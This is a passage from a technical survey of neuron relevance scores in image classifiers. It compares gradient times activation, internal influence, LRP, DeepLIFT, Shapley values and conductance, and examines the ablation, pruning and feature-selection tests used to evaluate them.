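Multiplying the two quantities gives $h_j\,\partial g/\partial h_j$, which does not change when a unit is rescaled in this way. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, derive it as an estimate of what happens when a neuron is set to zero:

$$g(h) - g(h \text{ with } h_j = 0) \;\approx\; h_j\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}.$$

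One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every neuron, whereas removing neurons one at a time takes a forward pass for each. Khakzar and colleagues use the absolute value of this estimate, which hides whether a neuron supports or opposes the class. A common variant replaces $h_j$ with $h_j - h'_j$ to measure from a nonzero baseline $h'_j$.

Gradient times activation assumes that the gradient at the image stays the same as the activation falls to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues give two small counterexamples, each with an error that appears in both the preprint and the published version. The one about saturation should use the network $z = \min(y, 1)$ with $y = 2x$, for which gradient times activation is 0 at $x = 1$ while conductance is 1. The paper prints $\max(y, 1)$ instead, which is not saturated at $x = 1$. Gradient times activation would then be 2, although the output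 rises by only 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

In the overshoot case, $y = x$ and $g(y) = \max(y - 1, 0)$. The paper sets the input just below 1, at $1 - \epsilon$, and gives the gradient there as 1, but it is 0, so gradient times activation correctly gives 0. The example needs an input just above 1. At $y = 1 + \epsilon$, the gradient is 1 and gradient times activation gives $1 + \epsilon$, while conductance gives $\epsilon$, which equals the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) had already given a correct version with a threshold of 10, in which the score jumps from 0 to 10 as the input crosses the threshold, while the output hardly changes.

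Biases cause both errors. A network built from ReLU and max-pooling is linear in the neighbourhood of almost any image, so we can write

$$g(h) = \sum_j h_j\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j} + \beta,$$

where $\beta$ collects the effect of all the biases above the layer. The scores therefore miss the class score by exactly $\beta$. In the saturated network $\beta = 1$, and the constant takes all the credit. In the overshoot case $\beta = -1$, and the unit gets 1 too much. Without biases above the layer, $\beta$ is zero and gradient times activation is complete.

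Dhamdhere and colleagues say that an extension of the overshoot case would also give the wrong sign, but they don't give the details. One possibility is $g(y) = y - 2\max(y - 2, 0)$, which rises until $y = 2$ and then falls. At $y = 3$ the output is 1, up from 0 at $y = 0$, but the gradient is $-1$ and the score is $-3$.

### Internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average the gradient over a set of images instead of multiplying it by the activation:

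$$\mathrm{Inf}_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{h(x)} P(x)\, dx.$$

The user chooses the distribution $P$. If it contains a single image, internal influence is just the gradient. If it covers all images of a class, the score shows which neurons matter to that class in general. It can also cover the line of images from a baseline to the input, which is the version that Dhamdhere and colleagues compare with conductance:

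$$\mathrm{Inf}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha.$$

The only thing missing, compared with conductance, is the factor $dh_j/d\alpha$, the rate at which the activation changes along the line.

The user also chooses the output quantity $g$, which can be the output for one class or the difference between two. Leino and colleagues examined a middle layer of VGG-16 for a photograph of a sports car. For the "sports car" output, the two most influential units picked out a wheel and the side of the car. For "sports car" minus "convertible", the most influential unit picked out the hard top, which distinguishes the two classes. This choice is not specific to internal influence, and conductance can explain a difference between classes just as well.

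Leino and colleagues derive their formula from axioms, starting with the influence of inputs. In a linear model, the influence of an input must equal its coefficient. Two functions with the same partial derivative with respect to an input wherever $P$ has support must give that input the same influence. The influence under a mixture of distributions must be the same mixture of the influences under each distribution. Under these axioms, we can replace the function at a single image with a linear one that has the same slope, so the influence there must be that slope. Any $P$ is a mixture of single images, so the influence must be the average slope over $P$. Two further axioms extend this to hidden neurons. The score must not depend on how the rest of the network is divided into layers, and a neuron that reproduces an input exactly must have that input's influence.

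Internal influence and conductance differ because of the axiom about linear models. Under this axiom, a neuron with weight 2 has an influence of 2, however active it is. The axioms for conductance imply that its score is 2 times the change in its activation. The two theorems are therefore based on different views of importance, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

The same disagreement explains the third counterexample from Dhamdhere and colleagues. Let the hidden neuron compute $f(x) = -x$ and let the output be $g(y) = y$. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to $-1$. The neuron's conductance is therefore $-1$, but its internal influence is $+1$ for every input and every path, because $g$ has slope 1 everywhere. A ReLU never outputs $-1$, but the two measures also have opposite signs whenever a unit is less active on the image than on the baseline. For example, a unit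 that responds to darkness could drop from 3 on a black baseline to 2 on a photograph. With an output weight of $+1$, its influence would be $+1$ and its conductance $-1$.

Leino and colleagues reply that attribution is how much of the output one can ascribe to a neuron, while influence is how sensitive the output is to that neuron. They see no reason why a measure of sensitivity should be complete. Even among the power indices of cooperative game theory, which divide credit among voters or players, one well-known index is complete and another is not. Which one is appropriate depends on how independently the players act.

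This reply is fair, because the layer in all three counterexamples contains a single neuron, so completeness alone requires its score to equal the change in output. The examples will convince only a reader who already wants completeness, and they give no reason to prefer conductance to any other complete method. The saturation case is some evidence against the plain gradient, which is zero even though the output depends on the neuron. But averaging the gradient over the line from the baseline gives 0.5, so internal influence at least detects the dependence.

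When $P$ consists of real photographs, internal influence also has the advantage of using gradients only at images like those the network was trained on, whereas conductance also needs gradients at darkened images. The version that Dhamdhere and colleagues chose for their comparison loses this advantage because it averages over the same darkened images. A more serious weakness for ranking units is that internal influence ignores the scale of the activations, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out in their paper on Neuron Integrated Gradients. Leino and colleagues suspect that attribution and influence will have complementary uses.

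### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the class score at the output and passes it down one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. In the basic rule, neuron $j$ receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{h_j w_{jk}}{b_k + \sum_i h_i w_{ik}}\, R_k,$$

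where $k$ runs over the neurons of the layer above, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$ and $b_k$ is the bias of $k$.

In a ReLU network, this is equivalent to gradient times activation. Suppose the relevance of each neuron in the layer above is its activation times its gradient, $R_k = h_k G_k$. If neuron $k$ is active, the denominator equals $h_k$ and cancels, which leaves $R_j = h_j \sum_k w_{jk}G_k$. The sum is the gradient at neuron $j$, so the same relation holds one layer down. Shrikumar and colleagues cite this equivalence, up to a scaling factor, for the original LRP rules without their adjustments for numerical stability.

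Basic LRP therefore makes the same errors in the saturation and overshoot cases. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image* (2021) describes the total relevance as constant from layer to layer, which requires leaving the bias out of the denominator. With that change, the neuron in the overshoot case gets the correct score of $\epsilon$, but saturation remains a problem. If a network implements the cap as $1 - \max(1 - y, 0)$, the ReLU outputs zero at $y = 2$, so no relevance passes through it to $y$.

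### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, solves this by working with differences from a baseline, which they call the reference. Let $\Delta$ stand for the difference between a value on the image and the same value on the reference. The contributions $C_j$ of a layer's neurons to the output must satisfy

$$\sum_j C_j = \Delta S,$$

which is completeness under the name "summation-to-delta". DeepLIFT computes each contribution as $C_j = m_j\,\Delta h_j$. The multiplier $m_j$ takes the place of the gradient and follows a similar chain rule, so one backward pass computes the multipliers of every layer. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) names this as the difference from LRP, which determines the relevances themselves at each layer.

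For a linear operation, the multiplier is the weight. For a non-linear function of one variable, $y = f(x)$, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y/\Delta x$, the average slope between the reference and the image. With a reference of zero, the multiplier in the saturation case is $1/2$ and the change in $y$ is 2, which gives the correct score of 1. In the overshoot case, the multiplier is $\epsilon/(1 + \epsilon)$, and multiplying by the activation gives $\epsilon$. In the sign case, the score is $-1$, which is also correct.

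DeepLIFT can also detect units that substitute for each other. If two units both have an activation of 1 and the output is $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$, both gradients are zero, and removing either unit alone doesn't change the output. DeepLIFT still gives each unit an attribution of $1/2$.

The Rescale rule does less well when the output is the smaller of two activations. Let $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 2$, with $\min(h_1, h_2)$ computed as $h_1 - \max(h_1 - h_2, 0)$. The ReLU is active and its multiplier is 1, so $h_1$ receives $3 - 3 = 0$ and $h_2$ receives the whole output, 2. Yet setting either activation to zero would reduce the output to zero. Integrated gradients, taken along a straight path from zero, gives the same split because $h_2$ is smaller than $h_1$ along the whole path.

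Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje added the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It separates the positive part of the change at the ReLU's input, here $+3$, from the negative part, $-2$. It then measures each part's effect with and without the other part present, and averages the two results. Adding $+3$ first raises the ReLU's output by 3, but adding it after $-2$ raises the output by only 1, so the average is $+2$. The same calculation gives $-1$ for the negative part. After subtraction, $h_1$ receives $3 - 2 = 1$ and $h_2$ receives $+1$.

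DeepLIFT's drawback is that its scores can depend on how a network implements a function. In an appendix to the published paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues consider two neurons whose product is the output. Replacing the second neuron with two neurons, each equal to the square root of the original, doesn't change the output but lowers the first neuron's score from $1/2$ to $1/3$ under DeepLIFT, LRP and Deep SHAP (a related method that approximates Shapley values). This happens because all three methods treat the factors of a product alike. Conductance still gives the first neuron $1/2$.

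DeepLIFT's published rules do not actually cover products, but the problem also arises with ReLUs alone. Take two units with activations $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, a reference of zero, and the following two formulas, which agree for all non-negative activations:

$$\max(h_1 - 1 - h_2,\, 0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\big(\max(h_1 - 1,\, 0) - h_2,\, 0\big).$$

Both formulas give an output of 1. With the Rescale rule, the scores are 1.5 and $-0.5$ under the formula on the left, but 2 and $-1$ under the one on the right. If the two activations grow in proportion as the image brightens, conductance is 1.5 and $-0.5$ for both formulas. This matters more when comparing networks than when studying one fixed network.

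DeepLIFT is fast. On a small digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues measured about 15 seconds for DeepLIFT and 564 seconds for Neuron Integrated Gradients with 10 steps. Part of the gap comes from their code for Neuron Integrated Gradients, which processed one image at a time. They say better batching would speed it up.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint reward among players. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply it to the filters of a network. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ filters and let $V(T)$ be the network's performance when only the filters in the subset $T$ work normally. The value of filter $i$ is

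$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(T\cup\{i\}) - V(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}.$$

Equivalently, the Shapley value of filter $i$ is the change in performance when it is switched on, averaged over all orders in which the filters can be switched on one at a time. For the two interchangeable units with output $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$, the first one switched on adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets $1/2$.

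The Shapley values add up to $V(N) - V(\varnothing)$. Ghorbani and Zou write the total as $V(N)$, which is the same if the network's performance is zero with every filter off. The Shapley value is the only way to divide this total among the filters that meets three conditions: a filter that never changes the performance gets zero, two filters that are interchangeable in every subset get equal values, and the values for a sum of performance measures are the sums of the values for each measure. Since $V$ can be any measure, including accuracy over a whole dataset, the method needs no gradients.

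Shapley values cannot be calculated exactly for a large network. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its final scores, so the sum for each filter would cover $2^{17{,}215}$ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the filters. They skip the parts of an order in which so few filters are on that the network has stopped working, and they stop sampling a filter once it is clear whether it belongs to the top 100. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter, and stopping early reduced this to fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The resulting ranks had a correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling.

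Ghorbani and Zou see an advantage in their method's accounting for interactions between filters in different layers. But the method also splits credit across layers. In a chain of ten filters, one per layer, where the output requires all ten, each filter gets a tenth of the total. Conductance divides the total separately within each layer, so each filter in the chain would get all of it. A filter's Shapley value over the whole network is therefore not comparable with its conductance.

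Khakzar and colleagues avoid the competition between layers by considering only subsets of neurons from the same layer. The number of subsets is still exponential, so they approximate the Shapley values by integrating gradients in 50 steps along a straight line from zero activation in the hidden layer. This method differs from conductance. They prove that if removing a neuron means setting it to zero, then a neuron with zero activation on the image has a Shapley value of zero, which conductance does not guarantee.

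The guarantee no longer holds if removing a unit means something other than setting its output to zero. Ghorbani and Zou fix a removed filter's output at its average over a set of validation images, because zeros would disturb the average signal that the next layer receives. Suppose we apply this rule to the "harbour" score of a summer photograph, where the snow unit has zero activation. Removing the unit then raises its activation to the average and lowers the score, so the absence of snow counts in favour of "harbour".

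The table lists all these scores with conductance for comparison. The costs are for one image unless stated otherwise.

| Score | Sign | Completeness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | Never negative after ReLU | No | One forward pass |
| Gradient | Direction of the effect of a small increase | No | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times activation | Wrong if the slope at the image differs in sign from the overall effect | Only without biases above the layer | One forward and one backward pass |
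| Internal influence | Average direction of the effect of a small increase | No | One forward and one backward pass per image in the distribution |
| Basic LRP | As for gradient times activation | Only if biases receive no share | One forward and one backward pass |
| DeepLIFT | Contribution relative to the reference | Yes | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Shapley value | Average effect of switching the unit on | Yes, over the chosen set of units | Exponential if exact; thousands of evaluations per unit if sampled, each on a batch of images |
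| Conductance | Contribution along the path from the baseline | Yes | One forward and one backward pass per step |

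## How relevance scores are tested

Nobody knows the true relevance of a hidden unit in a trained network, so researchers test a relevance score by comparing it with something that should correlate with relevance, most often the effect of switching units off. The tests in this section need no concept labels. Their results depend heavily on how many units researchers remove at once and what they replace them with.

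### Switching off one filter at a time

The 2018 preprint by Dhamdhere and colleagues contains the most direct test of conductance. They tested GoogLeNet, an image classifier also called Inception, on 100 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they picked the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched them off one by one, and recorded how far the score of the predicted class dropped each time. They then correlated the drops with the conductances, and repeated the process for three other relevance scores. They ran a similar test on 100 inputs to a convolutional network that rates the sentiment of reviews.

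| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation does badly because it doesn't reflect the layers above, which determine whether a filter raises or lowers the score. This matters a lot in the sentiment network, where the filters' effects largely cancelled each other on most inputs. Internal influence has a negative correlation for a similar reason. It leaves out the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word), which were mostly negative, so omitting them often reversed the sign.

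Gradient times activation does better than conductance on both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues reasonably call this partly an artefact of the test. Switching off one filter moves its activation to zero while the rest of the layer stays as it was, and gradient times activation is the linear estimate of the effect of that change. A correlation of 0.92 therefore shows that the estimate is good. Conductance describes a different change, in which all the filters move together from the baseline to the image, so the two measures will disagree whenever filters interact. But the result is valid for someone who only wants to know what happens when one filter is switched off, because gradient times activation predicts that better and takes less computation.

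The test is also limited because the correlation includes only ten filters per image, chosen for their high scores. It would miss a filter that the network depends on but conductance ranks low. Each method's correlation also seems to use its own ten filters, in which case the four correlations in each column describe different filters.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many high-conductance filters they had to remove to change the predicted class. The average was 3.7 and the maximum was 16, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than 10. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. This large gap is understandable because a filter can have a steep gradient while barely being active, and removing such a filter has very little effect.

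The preprint doesn't give the same count for gradient times activation or for randomly chosen filters. A random control would probably have changed few predictions. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) includes such a control in a test of pixel attributions on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The test measures how well the class score recovers as the most relevant pixels return to the image. Removing a random set of channels left this measure at about 99.5% of its original value. Removing an equally large set that supported the prediction cut it to 34–43% for two common attribution methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

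### Units that substitute for each other

Single-unit ablation can give the wrong scores to units that overlap. In the earlier example of two interchangeable units, the output is $\min(y_1 + y_2,\, 1)$, and $y_1 = y_2 = 1$ on the image. DeepLIFT and the Shapley value both assign $1/2$ to each unit. Conductance does the same if both activations grow in proportion from zero as the image brightens, because the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest. Ablation gives each unit a score of zero, although removing both together would reduce the output to zero.

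The opposite error occurs when the output requires both units to be active. With the output $\max(y_1 + y_2 - 1,\, 0)$ and the same activations, conductance is again $1/2$ for each unit. Removing either unit reduces the output from 1 to 0, so ablation gives each a score of 1, and the two scores sum to twice the output.

Gradient times activation agrees with ablation in both cases, giving 0 and 0 in the first and 1 and 1 in the second. This can distort a correlation badly. Suppose we add a third unit with activation 1 to the redundant pair:

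$$g = \min(y_1 + y_2,\, 1) + 0.4\,y_3.$$

The conductances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to the output of 1.4. The ablation scores are 0, 0 and 0.4. Conductance has a correlation of exactly $-1$ with the ablation scores, while gradient times activation has a correlation of $+1$. So we can't treat the whole gap between 0.79 and a perfect correlation as error in conductance. Some of it may come from filters that can substitute for one another, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the error.

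### Removing groups of units

Removing several units at once helps with redundancy, because a backup unit can't compensate if it is removed too. Shrikumar and colleagues tested Neuron Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT this way on a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. In each of two convolutional layers, they selected the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black reference image, and reset them to those values. They compared the resulting change in the output with the sum of the neurons' relevance scores. The output was the top class score minus the average score over all classes, since a neuron that raises every class score equally doesn't affect the prediction.

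Completeness guarantees that the summed scores exactly match the change in output only if the whole layer returns to its reference values. When only some units are reset, the error shows how well the scores predict the effect of removing those units.

| Score | Mean absolute error, first layer | Mean absolute error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
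| Gradient times change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule throughout | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in fully connected layers | 422.2 | 145.7 |

The first three rows are almost the same, so this test gives no reason to integrate along a path instead of taking one gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, because a single gradient still fails under saturation. Compared with using the Rescale rule throughout, the RevealCancel rule reduced DeepLIFT's error by 7% in the first layer and 43% in the second, which suggests that positive and negative inputs offsetting each other caused much of the error. All the methods were tested on the same neurons, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in the conductance preprint. But the test involves one small network, and we can't tell from the average errors alone how large the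 actual changes were.

Lundstrom and colleagues used a much larger classifier, ResNet-152, and measured accuracy on the test set. They averaged each neuron's conductance over the training images and then set neurons to zero in order of rank. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked first preserved accuracy better than a random order did. In the fully connected second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. Lundstrom and colleagues think importance is spread evenly there, as one might expect with 1,000 classes.

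They repeated the experiment with conductance averaged over photographs of lemons. Removing the top-ranked neurons first quickly made the network fail on lemons. In the convolutional layer, removing the lowest-ranked neurons first made the network very accurate on lemons, while accuracy on the median class fell below the level for random removal. This high accuracy on lemons is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is measured only on photographs of lemons, and a network that called everything a lemon would score 100%.

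Leino and colleagues switched off neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, in order of internal influence, for images from five random ImageNet classes. They ranked the neurons once for each image and once for the whole class. The class score fell almost equally fast under both rankings, so the same neurons mattered for most images of a class. When they removed pixels in order of integrated gradients, a ranking for the whole class did much worse than one for the individual image, plausibly because a feature such as a wheel can appear anywhere in a photograph. The score also fell faster when they removed neurons than when they removed pixels, but this doesn't show that internal influence is the better method, because the two rankings apply to different layers.

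Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found that comparing attribution methods at different layers can mislead. They tested maps of relevant image regions on VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and some apparent differences between methods essentially vanished once they applied all the methods at the same layer. Methods that start from a late layer have an easier task because they explain less of the network.

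*From What to How* (2025) compares several scores on the same components of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The components are features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The test deletes features in order of their score, or adds them back, and tracks the output. A random order was always the worst. Gradient times activation and integrated gradients did better than the simpler baselines, and integrated gradients generally did best when the test deleted many features. This roughly fits the redundancy example, since a gradient at the image describes small changes and a large deletion moves the network far from its original state. With 10 steps, though, integrated gradients takes about ten times as much computation as gradient times activation.

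### What to put in place of a removed unit

Papers differ in how they switch off a filter. Dhamdhere and colleagues, Leino and colleagues, and Lundstrom and colleagues set its output to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues return the output to its value on the reference image. Ghorbani and Zou, in their work on Shapley values, replace it with its average over a set of images.

The choice of replacement value can even reverse the sign of the result. The darkness unit described earlier has an activation of 3 on a black baseline and 2 on a photograph, and an output weight of $+1$, so its conductance is $-1$. Returning it to its baseline value raises the score by 1, which agrees with the conductance. Setting it to zero lowers the score by 2, which makes the unit look like evidence for the class. If its average activation is 2.5, replacing it with the average raises the score by 0.5. All three results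 are correct, but each measures the effect of a different replacement.

In the conductance preprint, Dhamdhere and colleagues measure conductance from a baseline image but set removed filters to zero. These reference points don't match, because filters with positive biases may well be active on a black image. Gradient times activation measures from zero, which gives it an advantage in that test beyond the one they point out.

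*FlyHack* (2026) measures the effect of such mismatches in ten models of a fly's visual system, whose wiring follows a map of its neural connections. The models are not ordinary image classifiers, and the test removes single connections instead of units, but the models are small enough to test every connection and compare its measured effect with the estimates. The test replaces a connection's signal with zero, its average on other data, or its value on a contrasting input. Integrated gradients and a simpler method based on one gradient both ranked the important connections highly whichever replacement they assumed, but their estimates of effect size were accurate only when the assumed replacement matched the actual one.

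Even with matching replacements, both methods missed important connections. The test covered the 20 most important connections for each of two behaviours in each model, 400 in all. With replacement by the average, integrated gradients ranked 127 of these outside its top 40, and the simpler method did so for 72. About half of the missed connections were inhibitory (they reduce activity). A test restricted to a method's own top ten can't detect such omissions. As in GoogLeNet, the simpler method came closer to the effects of single removals.

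All of these replacements can also give the layers above a pattern of activity that no real image may ever produce, and that the network was not trained to handle. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from this unfamiliar pattern rather than from losing the unit's contribution. Khakzar and colleagues argue that zero is a more natural value for a neuron than black is for a pixel, because an inactive ReLU neuron indicates that its feature is absent. That seems right for one neuron, but the argument is weaker for a large group, since real images don't usually set thousands of neurons to zero and leave the others unchanged.

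### Keeping a few units and removing the rest

Another test is to keep only the units with the highest scores, rather than remove them, and see whether the network still works. Leino and colleagues built "class experts" from the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 neurons. An expert keeps the neurons with the strongest positive and the strongest negative influence on one class, and sets the rest of the layer to zero. It is used only to classify images as belonging to that class or not.

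| Class | Recall, original network | Recall, influence expert | Recall, activation expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Recall is the share of the class's images that the network recognises. Precision was 1.0 throughout, so the experts did not gain recall by labelling other images as chainsaws. The best influence experts used less than a quarter of the neurons, and as few as 1% were enough to match the original network. Experts based on average activation needed at least half of the neurons to match it, and very small ones recognised nothing. Leino and colleagues report the best of many combinations of positive and negative neurons for both kinds of expert, so the comparison is fair.

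It is surprising that a network does better with most of a layer missing. Presumably the missing neurons had supported other classes, so without them an image of a chainsaw is less likely to be mistaken for something else. The experts are good evidence that influence finds neurons that are sufficient for a class, but weaker evidence about how the intact network reaches its decision.

Khakzar and colleagues show how far these two things can come apart. A common approach to pruning looks for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the network's output, and researchers had taken such sets to be the critical pathways for an image. Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that satisfies this objective while deliberately seeking out irrelevant neurons:

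1. Estimate the contribution of every neuron by the absolute value of gradient times activation.
2. Remove the neuron with the smallest contribution, but skip all silent neurons.
3. Recompute the contributions and repeat.

Skipping the silent neurons can affect the result even though they contribute nothing on the original image, because each removal changes the inputs to later layers and can make some of them active. Khakzar and colleagues ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until only 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of these had been silent in the intact network. With a published pruning method that learns a multiplier for every neuron, the figure was about 8% when all the multipliers started at 1, and higher when they started at random values.

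Sets selected by contribution contain no silent neurons, but this is true by definition, because both contribution scores that Khakzar and colleagues use are zero for a silent neuron. The comparison gives a reason to distrust pruning, but it doesn't test the contribution scores.

Their pictures come closer to a test. To make each one, they restricted the network to a selected set of neurons and generated an image that maximised the class score. When 98% of the neurons were removed for a photograph of figs, the sets selected by contribution produced recognisable figs, while most of the pruned sets produced something like noise. The two contribution scores, one based on integrated gradients and one on a single gradient, selected increasingly similar neurons towards the end of the network, so the choice between them matters most in the early layers.

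Melander and colleagues used both removal and preservation in ResNet-50. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each channel's integrated-gradients contributions to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together, and trained another on the channels' activations for comparison. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the group that correlated best with the class and either removed its main channels or kept only those. With groups based on contributions, removing fewer channels was enough to eliminate recognition of the class. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

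This is some of the best evidence that contributions identify channels better than activations do, because it covers every class and checks for damage to other classes. However, it tests a whole procedure, including the autoencoder and the choice of group, and doesn't compare integrated gradients with other relevance scores.

### Training a new classifier on the top filters

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested the scores without removing anything. If certain filters are consistently important for a class, their activity should help to recognise new images of that class. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes: five breeds of dog, five kinds of water vessel and two random sets. Each class had about 30 training images and 20 test images. For each relevance score, they selected the filters with the highest total for any class and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone.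 The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy over all four sets. Guessing would be correct about 20% of the time.

| Score | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |

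Conductance leads in every column, by about 12 percentage points with 5 filters and 3 with 20. The test sets are small. All the percentages for the water vessels are multiples of 1/82, which suggests 82 test images. On that task, internal influence beats conductance with 15 filters by 71.95% to 70.73%, a difference of one image. If the other sets are about the same size, the overall lead of 12 points is probably real, but the lead of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

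The published version from 2019 drops the ablation study, including the correlations and the count of 3.7 filters. It keeps the feature-selection results unchanged and adds a similar test on text, in which a convolutional network sorts 566 test questions into five types. With 5 filters, conductance reaches 86.58%, internal influence 80.58%, gradient times activation 73.16% and activation 54.17%. With 20 filters, all four are between 91% and 94%.

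So the peer-reviewed case for conductance rests on the axioms and on feature selection, which is an indirect test of relevance. The new classifier learns its own weights from scratch, so a filter can be very useful to it even if the original network doesn't use that filter for those classes. The sky unit in the "harbour" example has zero relevance, but a new classifier could well use it to tell harbours from kitchens. The test favours filters that carry information about a class, whereas relevance depends on what the original network does with that information. In most trained networks, the filters that carry this information are probably also the relevant ones, and the test works only if they are.

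### Relevance to one region, or to another unit

Lundstrom and colleagues also tested their regional version of conductance, which counts only the pixels in a chosen region $R$. They approximate the score of neuron $j$ as

$$\mathrm{Cond}_{R,j} \approx \lVert d\rVert \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\left[h_j\!\Big(x^{(k)} + \frac{\hat d}{n}\Big) - h_j\big(x^{(k)}\big)\right],$$

where $x^{(k)}$ are the images on the line from the baseline, $d$ is the difference between image and baseline inside the region and zero outside it, $\lVert d\rVert$ is its length and $\hat d = d/\lVert d\rVert$. There is a simple check on the number of steps. A neuron's scores for the region and for the rest of the image should add up to its total conductance.

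Lundstrom and colleagues scored the neurons in a convolutional layer of ResNet-152 for their relevance to the right-hand light in a photograph with two traffic lights, then removed the top 1%. The network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.9809 to 0.9958, and the pixel attributions moved to the left-hand light. Removing the top 1% by total conductance instead lowered the confidence to 0.9391 and scattered the attributions over a broad area. As they removed more neurons in order of relevance to the right-hand light, the attributions inside the box around that light added up to a negative number and those outside it to a positive one. The total across the image stayed high until they had removed about half of the layer.

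The result is convincing evidence that the method finds neurons tied to a particular place. It also shows redundancy in the network. Someone who looked only at the confidence would conclude that the neurons for the right-hand light were irrelevant, but the network could still use another traffic light. However, Lundstrom and colleagues use integrated gradients both to select the neurons and to judge the outcome, so the shift in attributions is not a fully independent check.

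Relevance can also be measured for another hidden unit instead of a class. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) score how much each unit contributes to a given unit in the next layer. They find the image patches that activate the upper unit most strongly, then apply integrated gradients between the two layers on those patches. To test the scores, they remove one lower unit at a time and check whether the upper unit still responds most strongly to the same patches. They report a strong correlation between the size of a unit's score and how much the set of patches changes when that unit is removed. A unit can therefore measurably affect what another unit detects, regardless of its effect on the final class.

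Cao and colleagues and Khakzar and colleagues both integrate along a straight line from zero in the hidden layer, rather than using conductance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution in language models also leave out conductance, which it calls "arguably the most principled application" of integrated gradients to hidden units. Conductance follows a different path, which can give quite different scores, so support for the straight line doesn't automatically carry over to conductance.

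### Randomising the weights

A relevance score should change if the network's weights change. A standard check replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and compares the attributions before and after. Some popular methods that score pixels, such as guided backpropagation, produce nearly the same picture for a trained network as for a random one, so they can't explain what the network has learned.

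Khakzar and colleagues ran this check on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, and their method passed. But they compared pixel maps, which they obtained by selecting neurons with high contributions and taking the gradient through those neurons alone. The maps could change because the selected neurons changed, because the gradient changed, or both. Their other experiments also evaluated pixel maps, so they support the neuron scores only indirectly. In one, they removed the pixels that a method rated most important, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. Maps based on neuron contributions did much better than integrated gradients applied directly to pixels, and about as well as Grad-CAM.

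It would be easy to test hidden-unit scores directly by randomising only the layers above the units and checking whether the units' ranking changes. Raw activation is bound to fail because it doesn't depend on those layers. Gradient times activation and conductance both include the gradient from those layers, so they should normally pass.

Rao and colleagues use a stricter test for image regions, which would also work for units. They arrange four images in a grid and cut the connections between three of them and the class score, so any relevance a method assigns to those three must be wrong. Cutting all of a unit's outgoing connections would likewise make its true relevance exactly zero. Such a test can catch a method that assigns relevance to disconnected units, but it can't determine how relevance should be divided among the units that remain connected.

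## Matching units to concepts, and how reliable the match is

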